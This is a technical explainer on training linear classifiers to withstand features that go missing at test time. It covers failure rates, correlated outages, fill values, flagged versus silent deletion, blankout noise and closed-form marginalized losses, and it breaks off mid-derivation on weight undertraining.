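# Robustness to Feature Deletion at Test Time: Training Classifiers with Blankout Noise

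## What it means to lose features at test time

A classifier is robust to feature deletion if it still predicts correctly when some of its inputs are missing. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or patients into ill and healthy. It works from features, which are numbers that describe each case, such as the count of a word or the result of a blood test. Engineers usually collect these numbers carefully while they build the system, but in daily use a sensor can break or a computation can run too long, leaving the classifier without a number it depends on.

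The linear classifier is the simplest kind in which to study the problem. It has one weight for each feature and one further number, the bias. To classify a case, it multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

A positive score means one class and a negative score the other, and the distance from zero is a rough measure of confidence. Learning means choosing the weights and the bias using training data, which are cases whose correct class is already known. Test data are other cases, held back from training, that stand in for those the classifier will handle in use. "Test time" therefore refers to both this evaluation and actual use.

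Computing a linear classifier's weighted sum requires a number for every feature, so when a feature is missing, the software must substitute a fill value, usually zero. A zero removes the feature's contribution from the score but leaves the bias and the other weights unchanged, even though training set that bias for the complete sum.

### The setting and its origin

Most machine learning assumes that test cases statistically resemble training cases. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) drops this assumption by supposing that every training example is complete but that features may be deleted later. The title has since become a name for this setting.

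One of Globerson and Roweis's examples is a spam filter. Words that indicate spam in the training mail, such as "hurricane", may be absent from the spam of later months. Another example is a digital camera that feeds a face recognition system. Over time a few of its pixels die through hardware or transmission faults, and a classifier that gives any single pixel too much weight then loses a good deal of accuracy. Although a dead pixel gives a false reading and a count of zero for an absent word is correct, the effect on the classifier is the same, since an input that carried weight in training now contributes nothing. Globerson and Roweis noted that a deleted feature could also be marked as unavailable or take random values, but they chose to set deleted features to zero because that suits these examples.

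*Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features* (Dekel, Shamir and Xiao, 2009) adds a medical example. The builders of a diagnosis system can make sure that every patient in the training set gets every test, but new patients will have some results missing because of technical difficulties or because their insurance covers a different set of tests. A system can also delete features deliberately. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues, 2014) describes a search engine that computes a feature reliably while gathering training data, but drops it in live use whenever the computation exceeds a time limit.

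Many live systems today resemble the search engine. They read precomputed features, such as the number of events in the last minute, from a fast database called a feature store, and those values can be out of date by the time they are read. Rajula (2026), in *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag*, tested a policy that discards any value too old for the decision at hand and substitutes the last one that was fresh enough. On a working pipeline with synthetic events, and with the permitted age set at 70% of the worst-case delay, the policy discarded the one-minute count on about 60% of requests, so a feature can be missing from most requests even when no component has failed.

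Monitoring networks also still lose physical sensors to faulty detectors, dropped communication links and power cuts, according to *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026). *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) reports that almost every published evaluation of models that read the instruments on fusion experiments has assumed complete and clean sensor data, although recording systems that start late leave gaps covering 10–16% of the signal history. The usual test of these models therefore still leaves out the loss of features that Globerson and Roweis described twenty years ago.

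Globerson and Roweis discussed feature deletion again, with Teo and Smola, in a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (2008), edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. Dataset shift is any difference between the training and test distributions. They classify deletion as covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and class stays the same. That label fits only loosely when deleted features are set to zero, because the same reading no longer supports the same conclusion. A black pixel in the training images always meant a dark spot in the scene, but one from a damaged camera may mean nothing. More usefully, they point out that resistance to deletion has value even when nobody is attacking the system, because it keeps a classifier from giving too much weight to single features that only looked informative in training.

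### Three alarm sensors

A small example shows the damage. Suppose that three sensors each read 1 in an emergency and 0 otherwise, and that a positive score sounds an alarm. One classifier has weights (4, 1, 1) and another has (2, 2, 2), both with a bias of −3. They give identical scores on complete data, +3 in an emergency and −3 otherwise. The table gives their scores in an emergency when some sensors have failed and read 0.

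| Sensors lost | Score with weights (4, 1, 1) | Score with weights (2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | +3 |
| Sensor 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Sensor 2 or sensor 3 | +2 | +1 |
| Sensors 2 and 3 | +1 | −1 |
| Sensor 1 and one other | −2 | −1 |
| All three | −3 | −3 |

The uneven classifier misses the emergency whenever sensor 1 is gone, while the even classifier misses it only when two or more sensors are gone. If each sensor fails independently with probability r (the failure rate), the uneven classifier misses an emergency with probability r. The even classifier misses one with probability 3r²(1−r) + r³, because there are three ways to lose exactly two sensors, each with probability r²(1−r), and one way to lose all three, with probability r³. At r = 0.1, the probabilities are 10% for the uneven classifier and 2.8% for the even one. At r = 0.01, they are 1% and about 0.03%, a much larger ratio.

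Equal weights are not always better, however. At r = 0.5 both classifiers miss half of all emergencies, and at higher failure rates the equal-weight classifier misses more. At r = 0.7 it misses 78%, compared with 70% for the other. It needs any two sensors to be working, which is less likely than one particular sensor working when most sensors are down. The best weights therefore depend on the failure rate, which the training data do not contain.

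Ordinary training methods add a penalty on large weights, known as regularization. In this example, the common penalty on squared weights would choose the even classifier over (4, 1, 1), since its squares sum to 12 rather than 18. A penalty on absolute sizes would treat the two alike, at 6 each. But the sensors here are identical, while real features differ in quality. If sensors 2 and 3 made occasional mistakes, training would have a reason to shift weight to sensor 1. Dekel and colleagues give the extreme case, in which one feature happens to equal the correct class and a learner with a squared penalty will probably put most of its weight on that feature. They add that penalties which push many weights to zero leave a classifier even more vulnerable to losing features.

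### Redundancy and its limits

Spreading the weight helps here because the sensors report the same fact three times. Dekel and colleagues call such redundancy among the features "a necessary prerequisite" for their approach. Van der Maaten and colleagues also credit redundancy for the robustness of their classifiers, but in a slightly different sense. They mean that training with random deletions keeps weight on each feature in case that feature survives. Training can build this redundancy into the weights only to the extent that the data are already redundant.

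For example, sensor 1 could instead detect smoke, sensor 2 flood water and sensor 3 gas, with any emergency involving only one of these. If the smoke sensor fails and reads 0, the classifier receives (0, 0, 0) during a fire, the same input it receives when there is no emergency. Any fixed rule, linear or not, must give the same answer in both cases. No choice of weights, amount of training data or estimate of the missing reading from the other two can distinguish them, because neither surviving feature carries the information needed to do so.

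For the same reason, every guarantee in this field assumes a limit on feature loss. Globerson and Roweis cap the number of features that can be deleted from each case, and observe that without a cap, the worst case is losing all of them. Dekel and colleagues assign each feature an importance value and cap the total value lost.

Rajula's simulation shows how abruptly errors can rise when the last few features are lost. Its decision rule was positive if any of five features indicated a positive decision. When the age limit was so short that the policy discarded all five features on every request, 92% of decisions were wrong. With a slightly longer limit, the policy still discarded more than three of the five features on average, but only 0.4% of decisions were wrong. The simulation applied a fixed threshold to synthetic events and used no trained model, so these percentages would not apply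 to another system. The pattern is to be expected when features overlap, because a few remaining features can provide nearly all the information needed for a decision.

### Noisy readings and gaps in the training data

Deleted features are easy to confuse with noisy ones, but a remedy for one problem can make the other worse. If the original alarm keeps its weights of (2, 2, 2) but its bias is raised from −3 to −1, a single working sensor is enough to sound it. An emergency then goes unnoticed only if all three sensors fail, so at r = 0.1 the share of missed emergencies falls from 2.8% to 0.1%. But if each sensor also has a 1% chance of reading 1 when nothing is wrong, the false alarm rate rises from about 0.03% to about 3%, because one wrong reading now sounds the alarm and the old bias required two.

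Measurements on real signals also show that a detector can tolerate lost channels without tolerating noise. Kurosawa (2026), in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, tested event detectors on seismic, fibre-optic and machine-vibration recordings, each reduced to eight channels. Kurosawa trained standard neural networks and a more elaborate design with internal redundancy in the same way, zeroing each channel at random with probability 0.2. When channels went missing at test time, the elaborate design did no better than the standard networks. When Kurosawa added noise somewhat stronger than the signal, the elaborate design kept an AUC of 0.939, while the convolutional networks fell to between 0.532 and 0.572. (AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random event above a random non-event, so 0.5 is guessing.)

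Kurosawa nevertheless attributes the elaborate design's resistance to noise mainly to the random zeroing, because removing it lowered the AUC at an even higher noise level from 0.899 to 0.603. That experiment shows that zeroing mattered for this design, but zeroing cannot have been sufficient, because the convolutional networks had the same training and failed.

In *Handling Missing Values when Applying Classification Models*, Saar-Tsechansky and Provost (2007) distinguish between values missing when a model is built and values missing when it makes a prediction, and note that research had mostly dealt with the former. Someone who builds a model from incomplete records can see the gaps and adjust for them. In the nightmare setting, the training records are complete, so they don't show which features will be missing at test time or how often. Measuring accuracy on complete held-out data won't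 reveal the model's weakness to missing features.

Three ways of preparing for deleted features recur in the literature. Blankout noise sets each feature to the fill value with probability q, the blankout rate, during training and leaves the surviving features unchanged. Worst-case training, of which Globerson and Roweis's FDROP is the original example, fits the weights using the limited set of deletions that would do the most harm to each training example. Imputation does not change the classifier but estimates the missing value before classification, often from the features that remain. All three require some knowledge of the failures in advance. Blankout noise requires a rate, worst-case training requires a cap on the number of deletions, and imputation requires knowing which features are missing.

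## Describing the failures to prepare for

Before training begins, the engineer needs a description of the failures the classifier will encounter. It should cover each feature's failure rate, which features fail together, how long failures last, what fill value the system supplies, whether failures are more likely for some inputs than others, and whether deletion is flagged or silent. Deletion is flagged if the system identifies the missing features, and silent if the fill value looks like a real reading. Since the training data are complete, most of this information must come from logs of the running system or a similar one.

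### Rates and durations

Failure rates can differ widely between sensors within one network. *LoRIS* (Pandey, Gray and colleagues, 2026) describes 850 sensors in hotels and student residences in Australia and Slovenia. The average sensor delivered 80.9% of its expected messages, with a standard deviation of 18.3 percentage points between sensors. Assigning the average loss of 19% to every sensor would overstate the losses of most and badly understate those of the worst. Van der Maaten and colleagues let each feature d have its own blankout rate, q_d, and suggest measuring how often a feature misses its time limit and using that frequency in training.

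The rate of missing data also changes over time. *The Tethys Dataset* (Amaxilatis, Sarantakos and colleagues, 2026) covers seven years of hourly readings from the water meters of 24 public and commercial buildings. The share of readings that arrived peaked at 84% in 2020 and fell to 40% by 2024 before partly recovering, so an estimate from the early years would have been far too optimistic by 2024.

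Simulated rates can be even less accurate. At one setting, Rajula's working pipeline discarded the one-minute event count on 60% of requests, but the simulation never did, because its requests always arrived just after the software recalculated the count, when it was freshest. Once Rajula randomized their timing, the simulated rate matched the measured one.

A failure rate of 5% can mean one lost message in twenty, or a sensor that is down for 18 days in a row each year. For a classifier that looks at one input at a time, the difference matters mainly because it determines what can replace the missing reading. Nearly half of the hotel sensors report temperature and humidity every minute, and Pandey and colleagues point out that one lost message removes almost no information, because the previous reading is nearly the same. But when someone accidentally unplugged a gateway, the device that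 relays the sensors' messages, no readings arrived from 235 sensors between 12 January and 15 March 2026, a gap too long for a January reading to be a reasonable substitute for one in March.

*Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* measures this effect for traffic sensors. Its method, which uses data from the sensors still working, beat repeating the last reading by 47% when the outage covered all the history used for the forecast, but by only 9.4% when three quarters of that history was available.

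Long outages also make failure rates harder to estimate. The unplugged gateway caused more than 14,000 sensor-days of missing data, but it was a single event, and there might be none or three like it the next year. Logs should therefore record the number of separate outages as well as the number of missing readings.

### Features that fail together

Individual failure rates don't show how often features fail together, which can matter more than the rates themselves. Suppose a classifier has eight features, each missing 5% of the time. If they fail independently, all eight are present with probability 0.95⁸, or 66.3%, so at least one is missing in 33.7% of inputs. The probability of losing exactly k features is C(8,k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁸⁻ᵏ, where C(8,k) is the number of ways to choose k features from eight. Summing this from k = 4 to k = 8 gives a 0.037% probability of losing at least four features.

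Now suppose the features reach the classifier through two hubs, four features to each, and each hub fails independently 5% of the time. Each feature still fails 5% of the time, but all four features on a hub now fail together.

| | Eight independent features | Two hubs with four features each |
|---|---|---|
| Average number missing | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| At least one missing | 33.7% | 9.75% |
| Four or more missing | 0.037% | 9.75% |
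| All eight missing | about 4 in 100 billion | 0.25% |

Features fail on fewer occasions with the hubs, but losing half or more of them at once is about 260 times as likely. A log that lists only each feature's failure rate would be the same with or without the hubs.

The weight also has to be spread over sensors that fail separately, because joint failure can cancel the benefit of spreading it. The alarm with equal weights on three sensors missed 2.8% of emergencies at a failure rate of 10%, because two sensors seldom failed at once. If all three share a power supply that fails 10% of the time, the alarm misses 10%, the same as if it relied on one sensor.

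The water meters show that real failures can be far from independent. Overall, 43.9% of the expected readings were missing. Amaxilatis and colleagues found a total of 595 days' worth of hours in which at least 90% of the active meters had missing readings at once. If 40 meters each failed independently 44% of the time, 36 or more would fail together in fewer than two hours out of a billion, and the whole record covers only about 66,000 hours. The four longest episodes lasted 135, 94, 69 and 61 days. (The paper's abstract attributes all 595 days to these four, although they add up to 359.) Amaxilatis and colleagues infer that the fault lay in the shared path that carried the data to storage, since meters in separate buildings would not all stop by themselves.

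Overloading shared computing capacity can have the same effect without any broken equipment. In one of Rajula's simulations, a single pool of workers recalculated many users' features. Under light load, the policy discarded an average of 2.4 of the five features, and 0.4% of decisions were wrong. When requests for recalculation exceeded the pool's capacity, every feature became too old at the same time, and the error rate rose to 92%.

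The timing of missing data usually shows which kind of failure has occurred. Pandey and colleagues infer that a hotel guest has taken a sensor when it permanently stops reporting while its neighbours continue, whereas a gateway fault stops many sensors at once. Some groups of features that would fail together can be identified from the system's design before anything fails. The payment company Trustly assesses fraud risk with data from customers' banks, so a failure at one bank can remove a whole group of features. In *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference*, Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues (2025) began protecting this system by matching each group of features to the failure that would remove it. Grouping also leaves fewer combinations to prepare for. Eight features that fail separately can go missing in 255 combinations, but if they go missing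 only when one or both of two hubs fail, there are only three.

Standard tests often ignore groups of features that fail together. *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* (2026) acknowledges that real outages can be correlated in space and time, but removes sensors uniformly at random to keep its test general. Van der Maaten and colleagues likewise assume that features disappear independently. That assumption suits scattered losses, but a model needs training that deletes whole sensors or groups to handle shared failures.

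### Fill values

Replacing a reading x with a fill value f changes a linear classifier's score by w(f − x), where w is the feature's weight. On average the change is w(f − μ), where μ is the feature's mean. Many systems centre each feature by subtracting its training mean, so zero represents an average reading. Filling with zero then leaves the score unchanged on average, but the classifier still loses the information the reading gave about the individual case.

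Without centring, a zero can be an extreme reading. Suppose blood pressure has a mean of 120 and a weight of 0.05. Replacing a missing reading with zero then lowers the score by 6 on average, which may be enough to change the predicted class of nearly every patient. After centring, zero represents a pressure of 120. A patient whose true pressure is 160 still loses 2 points, but a patient with average pressure loses none.

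The fill value that a system supplies is often a side effect of its software. According to *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures*, some traffic sensor failures appear as zeros, which would otherwise mean an empty road, while others appear as high or constant readings. Each water meter in the Tethys data records all the water that has ever passed through it. When one of a building's two meters failed to report, the software counted its total as zero, so the building's total dropped by everything that meter had recorded. This affected 29.8% of the readings in two-meter buildings. Amaxilatis and colleagues removed all 205,200 false decreases by using the missing meter's last known total instead.

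The last value also worked well for Rajula's event counts. Letting an outdated count decay towards zero did slightly worse, because it hid ongoing activity. The best fill value depends on how the feature behaves.

A zero can do the same damage when it replaces a model's output. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, duplicated entries in the feature file for its bot detection system (Cloudflare, 2025). The file doubled in size and disrupted the network. ilert's *Postmortem Library*, a vendor's collection of incident summaries, adds that older parts of the network kept running but produced bot scores of zero. Customers whose rules acted on these scores got false positives, because the rules treated the default zero as a real score.

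Blankout training should use the fill value that the classifier will receive once deployed. Training with zeros does not prepare a classifier for a system that replaces missing features with −1 or repeats yesterday's reading.

### Failures that depend on the input

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data by the reason for the loss, following Donald Rubin's work in 1976. Data are missing completely at random if the chance of a loss does not depend on any of the values, as when a cleaner unplugs a gateway by mistake. They are missing at random, a confusing name, if the chance depends only on values that the system still observes, as when a humidity sensor shuts down in frost while a separate thermometer keeps recording the temperature. They are missing not at random if the chance still depends on the missing value itself after accounting for the observed values, as when a thermometer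 fails above 60 °C.

When a search feature times out mainly on long documents, whether it is missing depends on the input. If the system records document length, and length alone explains the time-outs, the feature is missing at random. If the length is unknown and long documents tend to have unusual values of the feature, it is missing not at random. In both cases, deleting the feature from randomly chosen training documents prepares the classifier for the wrong failures, because it learns to handle short documents without the feature when mostly long ones will lack it in use.

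Failures can do severe harm if they coincide with the cases that matter most. Suppose heat damages the alarm sensors, so that each fails 40% of the time in a fire and 1% of the time otherwise, and fires make up 1% of all cases. The overall failure rate in the log is then 1.4%. If failures are independent, the alarm with three equal weights would miss about 0.06% of fires at that rate, but it misses 35% at the actual rate during fires. Engineers can find such a pattern only by calculating failure rates separately for each class and for different ranges of the main features.

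A device's own rules may also cause this kind of loss. *LSM-2* (2025), a study of 1.6 million records from wearable devices, found long gaps whose pattern differed from sensor to sensor. Some occurred because the wearer took the device off, and others because the device switched off a particular sensor under a non-random rule.

### Flagged and silent deletion

Some failures leave an explicit mark in the data, such as null, the special value databases use for an empty entry. In five of the seven practitioner sessions in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), teams tracked statistics such as null counts on their models' inputs. One participant had discovered that a feature was arriving empty from an earlier stage of the pipeline. Nulls help only if something checks for them. *Zero-Scan Data Quality* (2026) describes a store of job embeddings (lists of numbers that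 represent jobs) where the share of nulls rose sharply over three days and degraded the models that used the embeddings before anyone noticed.

Other failures are not visible in the data. ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* describes an outage at Google in which a failed request for data returned the error code −1. Since −1 was also a valid value of the feature, the data looked normal, and the faulty values later entered the training set. Three of the water meters reported the same total for their entire record, and it is impossible to tell from the data whether the meters had stalled or the buildings had used no water.

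A common repair can hide a failure that was flagged. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) fills gaps with the last valid reading, as many live systems do, and notes that the model then receives no sign that anything is missing. Keeping the flag alongside the filled value avoids this, but detecting a sensor stuck at a plausible reading would still require a separate fault detector.

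Whether failures are flagged or silent matters even for a sensor that, when working, always reads 1 in an emergency and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 10% of cases are emergencies and that the sensor fails completely at random. If failures are flagged, then at any failure rate a 0 rules out an emergency and a missing reading leaves the probability of one at 10%. If failures are silent and also read 0, the probability of an emergency given a 0 depends on how often the sensor fails. It is 1.1% at a failure rate of 10% and 5.3% at a failure rate of 50%.

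Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) prove the general version in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*. They consider cases where the pattern of missing features changes between training and use, but the underlying features and outcomes stay the same. If the model also receives the flags as inputs, the relation between its inputs and the outcome does not change, and neither does the best possible predictor. The proof requires that failures be independent of the features or depend only on features that are never missing. Under these conditions the change is a true covariate shift, the label that Globerson and Roweis applied to feature deletion in general.

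A model with flags still needs to train on deletions, because a complete training set has no examples with a raised flag to teach it what to predict when a flag appears. A linear model may also need refitting when failure rates change, because it can be too simple to represent the best predictor.

Without flags, the best predictor itself changes, and an unadjusted linear one can do arbitrarily worse than always guessing the average outcome. One of Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton's examples has complete training data and a first feature that is always missing in use. To put numbers on it, let x₁ have mean 0 and variance 1, and let

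x₂ = −3x₁ + noise

y = 3x₁ + x₂ + noise

where y is the number to predict and each noise term is independent with mean 0 and variance 1. On complete data the best predictor is 3x₁ + x₂, with a mean squared error of 1. If x₁ silently becomes zero, the predictor is left with x₂ alone and its error rises to 10. Always guessing the average outcome, zero, would give an error of only 2. In training, the weight on x₁ cancelled the part of x₂ that came from x₁, and after the deletion nothing cancels it. The best weight for x₂ alone is 0.1, with an error of 1.9.

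Silent failures are also hard to count. A sensor that should read 1 half the time but loses half of its ones produces the same record as a sensor that should read 1 a quarter of the time and never fails. Zhou and colleagues get around this by comparing two sets of data. Deletion can turn a nonzero reading into zero but never the reverse, so if the training data are complete and only the failures have changed,

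r = 1 − (share of nonzero readings in use) / (share of nonzero readings in training)

A feature that is nonzero in 40% of training cases and 30% of cases in use therefore has a failure rate of 25%. The same reasoning applies to the medical records that motivated the paper. Only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 at one healthcare provider had a vaccination on record, while 75.7% to 90.3% of adults in the region had been vaccinated. If the tested adults were typical of the region, the records missed roughly half of their vaccinations.

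Once the rates are known, deleting training features at random at those rates gives the training cases the same distribution as the cases seen in use. This is blankout noise with q equal to r. Zhou and colleagues also derived a direct correction for linear models. On synthetic data with two redundant features, it reduced the error from 1.26 to 0.19 times the variance of the outcome.

Both methods lowered the AUC on real records from two hospitals. A model trained at the second hospital to predict deaths at the first had an AUC of 0.593 without adjustment, 0.555 with random deletion and 0.540 with the direct correction. The AUC also fell with both methods when the hospitals were swapped. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the hospitals' patients differed in other ways and that doctors chose tests according to the patient's condition. Either would violate the assumptions behind the correction,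 and counting nonzero readings would not reveal either problem.

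## Training a linear classifier with blankout noise

Blankout training adds one step to ordinary training: the random deletion of features from each example before the classifier scores it. The full procedure is:

1. Take a training example with features x and label y.
2. For each feature d, draw a number that is 0 with probability q_d and 1 otherwise. These numbers form the deletion mask.
3. Put the fill value in place of every feature whose mask is 0. Leave the other features and the label as they are.
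4. Compute the score of the altered example and its loss, a number that grows as the score gets worse for the correct label. Adjust the weights and the bias slightly to reduce the loss.
5. Go on to the next example, and draw a new mask whenever the same example comes round again.

The label stays the same, even when the mask removes everything that supported it, because a failed sensor does not change the facts it should have reported. In the earlier example with smoke, flood and gas sensors, a fire whose smoke reading is missing becomes (0, 0, 0) but keeps the label "emergency". Training on such examples moves the score for (0, 0, 0) towards the real chance of an emergency when the sensors give that reading.

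The bias has no mask, because it is part of the classifier and cannot fail as a sensor can. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2014) get the same result in *Dropout Training for Support Vector Machines* by treating the bias as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1 and is never deleted. Features that share a hub should share one random draw, so that the mask deletes all of them or none.

Neural network researchers call this kind of noise dropout, a method from 2012 that also deletes units inside the network. *Data Augmentation via Levy Processes* (2016) gives "blankout noise" as another name for dropout in single-layer models, such as linear classifiers.

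### From random copies to an exact average

An older way to train on corrupted data is to make and store M corrupted copies of each example in advance, then train on the enlarged set. The computation for each pass through the data then grows in proportion to M. In *Learning with Marginalized Corrupted Features*, van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2013) considered what happens as M grows without limit. By the law of large numbers, the average loss over an example's copies approaches its expected loss, which is the average loss over all possible masks, weighted by each mask's probability. Marginalized corrupted features (MCF) minimizes this expected loss directly, without making copies.

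Adding up the losses by hand is easy for two features, which have only four masks, but listing all 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ masks for 20,000 features is infeasible. MCF is practical because, for some loss functions, the sum over all masks reduces to a short formula.

Van der Maaten and colleagues also tested how quickly explicit copies approach the limit. They trained a linear classifier with squared loss to separate positive from negative Amazon book reviews, using about 2,000 reviews for training and 4,000 for testing. Each review was represented by its counts of the 20,000 most common words. The error tended to fall as they added copies, up to 256 of each review, but MCF with a blankout rate of 0.9 had the lowest error. At 256 copies the training set held about half a million reviews, while MCF needed only the original 2,000. The test reviews were complete, so the experiment measured ordinary accuracy rather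 than robustness to missing words. It also did not include the procedure above, which draws new masks on every pass instead of reusing a fixed set of copies.

### The closed form for squared loss

Squared loss is (score − y)², with y equal to +1 or −1. It is the easiest loss to average, because the expected square of any random quantity equals the square of its mean plus its variance. Leave out the bias for now, and write x̃ for the example after random deletion. If features disappear independently, the expected loss of one example is

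(Σ w_d E[x̃_d] − y)² + Σ w_d² Var[x̃_d]

where E is the mean over masks, Var is the variance over masks and each sum runs over the features. The formula needs only these two quantities for each feature. Under plain blankout with a fill value of zero, feature d equals x_d with probability 1−q and 0 with probability q, so

E[x̃_d] = (1−q)x_d  and  Var[x̃_d] = q(1−q)x_d²

The same formula works when deleted features are filled with a value other than zero. Subtracting that value from the feature throughout the data makes the fill value zero, and the bias compensates for the shift.

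The best weights follow from averaging the loss over the training set and setting its derivative to zero. Let S_ij be the average of x_i × x_j over the training examples, and c_i the average of x_i × y. The table of all the S_ij is the second-moment matrix, and its diagonal holds the average squares S_ii. After division by 1−q, the condition for each feature i is

S_ii w_i + (1−q) Σ_{j≠i} S_ij w_j = c_i

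With q = 0, these are the equations of ordinary least squares. Plain blankout keeps the diagonal entries of the matrix the same and multiplies the off-diagonal entries by 1−q. The off-diagonal entries measure how much two features overlap, so blankout makes each weight depend less on the other features' contributions. If no two features overlap, these entries are zero and blankout has no effect.

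Rescaled blankout divides each surviving feature by 1−q. The mean is then x_d, the same as without noise, and the variance is q/(1−q) × x_d². Compared with training without noise, this leaves the off-diagonal entries unchanged and multiplies the diagonal by 1 + q/(1−q), which is 1/(1−q). The resulting weights are 1−q times those from blankout without rescaling.

Implementations based on the 2014 paper by van der Maaten and colleagues should use its derivation instead of the printed solution, equation (8). The equation has q(1−q) where the variance in the paper's own table of noise types gives q/(1−q), apparently because it combines the mean of rescaled noise with the variance of plain noise. At q = 0.9, the printed version multiplies the diagonal by 1.09, but the correct factor is 10. It would also make the effect of blankout vanish as q approaches 1, when nearly every feature is missing.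 In 2013, "blankout" meant plain noise, but the 2014 table calls that "dropout" and uses "blankout" for rescaled noise.

For squared loss, the same derivation works for any pattern of joint failures if the factor 1−q in front of each S_ij is replaced by the probability that feature j is working given that feature i is. If two features share a hub and always fail together, this probability is 1, so training treats their overlap as ordinary training would. It gives them no extra weight as backups for each other, since neither works when the other fails.

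### Two sensors of unequal quality

Suppose that y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Sensor 1 reads y plus noise of variance 0.1, and sensor 2 reads y plus independent noise of variance 0.9. The average squares are 1.1 and 1.9, and the averages of x₁x₂, x₁y and x₂y are all 1, so the equations for plain blankout are

1.1w₁ + (1−q)w₂ = 1

(1−q)w₁ + 1.9w₂ = 1

Ordinary training, with q = 0, gives the weights (0.826, 0.092). Plain blankout at q = 0.5 gives (0.761, 0.326), which puts more than three times as much weight on the poorer sensor. The table shows the average squared loss for each combination of working sensors.

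| Sensors working | Ordinary training | Plain blankout, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.083 | 0.161 |
| Sensor 1 only | 0.099 | 0.115 |
| Sensor 2 only | 0.833 | 0.550 |
| Neither | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Average, each sensor failing half the time | 0.503 | 0.457 |

Blankout reduces the loss only when the better sensor is missing, and it nearly doubles the loss when both are working. If only sensor 1 could fail, the blankout weights would have the lower average loss when it failed more than about 22% of the time.

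In that case, though, there would be no reason to delete sensor 2 during training. Deleting only sensor 1, at a rate of 0.5, gives weights of (0.566, 0.377). With these weights, the average loss is 0.340 when sensor 1 fails half the time in use and sensor 2 never fails. Under the same conditions, training with equal blankout of both sensors gives a loss of 0.356, and ordinary training gives 0.458.

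Lower loss does not always mean fewer mistakes. With sensor 1 missing and no bias, the score is w₂x₂, which has the same sign as x₂ for any positive weight, so both classifiers make the same decisions. If the noise follows a normal distribution, both are wrong 14.6% of the time. With both sensors working, blankout raises the error rate from 0.04% to 0.28%.

Blankout training improves only the score here. When only sensor 2 is working, the score in positive cases averages 0.326, compared with 0.092 after ordinary training. The higher score matters if a system acts only above some threshold or uses the score as a measure of confidence. With three sensors and a bias, as in the earlier alarm example, spreading the weight does reduce the number of missed emergencies.

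The loss on complete inputs can rise much further when features are useful mainly in combination. In the earlier example from Zhou and colleagues, the predictor 3x₁ + x₂ used one feature to cancel part of the other, and its error rose from 1 to 10 without x₁. Weights that rely on this cancellation do poorly when either feature is often missing, so training with plain blankout of both features at q = 0.5 gives much smaller weights, (0.194, 0.129). The error without x₁ is then only 1.91, but the error on complete data is 1.80, little better than the 2 from always guessing the average.

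### Exponential and logistic loss

Squared loss penalizes a score of +3 for a positive example as heavily as a score of −1, although only the second is a mistake. Exponential loss, e^(−y × score), avoids this, since it keeps falling as the score moves further in the right direction. It also suits independent deletions, because the exponential of a sum is a product. Each feature contributes its own factor, and the expected loss is the product of the expected factors:

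e^(−yb) × Π [q_d + (1−q_d) e^(−y w_d x_d)]

The term q_d stands for the case in which the feature is missing and contributes a factor of 1.

Suppose two features each add 1 to the score in the correct direction, there is no bias, and q is 0.5. Each feature contributes a factor of 0.5 + 0.5e⁻¹ = 0.684, so the expected loss is 0.684² = 0.468. Averaging the loss over the four possible masks gives the same number. If one feature adds 2 and the other adds nothing, the expected loss is 0.568. On complete data the loss is e⁻² = 0.135 in both cases, so training favors the even split only because of the deletions.

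The exponential formula has no closed-form solution, and van der Maaten and colleagues minimized it with L-BFGS, a standard method that improves the weights step by step using the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Computing the gradient took about twice as long as for ordinary exponential loss. The loss is convex, meaning that it has no false valleys in which such a method could get stuck. (The 2014 paper gives the labels here as 0 and 1, but the formula needs −1 and +1, since a label of 0 would make the loss 1 whatever the weights.)

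Logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y × score)), is the usual choice when the classifier should give probabilities. The logarithm prevents the expected loss from splitting into factors. Van der Maaten and colleagues use Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. The expected loss is therefore at most

log(1 + e^(−yb) × Π [q_d + (1−q_d) e^(−y w_d x_d)])

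and training minimizes this upper bound. In the example with two equal features, the true expected loss is 0.362 and the bound is 0.384. With all the weight on one feature they are 0.410 and 0.450, so the bound ranks the two choices correctly. Its gradient took about ten times as long to compute as that of ordinary logistic loss. For squared loss the extra time was negligible, because solving the equations takes most of the time with or without blankout. With thousands of features, software should add the logarithms of the factors instead of multiplying the factors, or the product may become too small or too large for the computer to represent.

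Van der Maaten and colleagues compared Jensen's bound with a variational bound on four sets of Amazon reviews. The variational bound has an extra setting to tune and is always at least as close to the true expected loss, but Jensen's bound tended to give lower error. They suspect this is because the variational bound is not convex in the weights and the extra setting together, so training could stop at a poor solution.

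Support vector machines use hinge loss, which is zero once the score is far enough on the correct side and rises in a straight line otherwise. Because of the kink where the line begins, the average loss over masks has no simple formula. Chen and colleagues replace the problem with a series of squared-loss problems, each of which MCF can average exactly. Each round recalculates every example's influence, giving more to examples whose score, averaged over deletions, is close to the kink, and then solves for new weights.

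These formulas save the most work when the classifier is linear and features fail independently. In more complicated cases, drawing random masks is simpler and requires no change to the loss function. Van der Maaten and colleagues published MATLAB code for all three of their losses in the linear case. The code's web page, *Marginalized Corrupted Features*, lists a demonstration script for the nightmare setting.

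### Weight undertraining

The second of the two-sensor equations shows why blankout raises the weight on the poorer sensor. Rearranged, it reads

w₂ = (1 − (1−q)w₁) / 1.9

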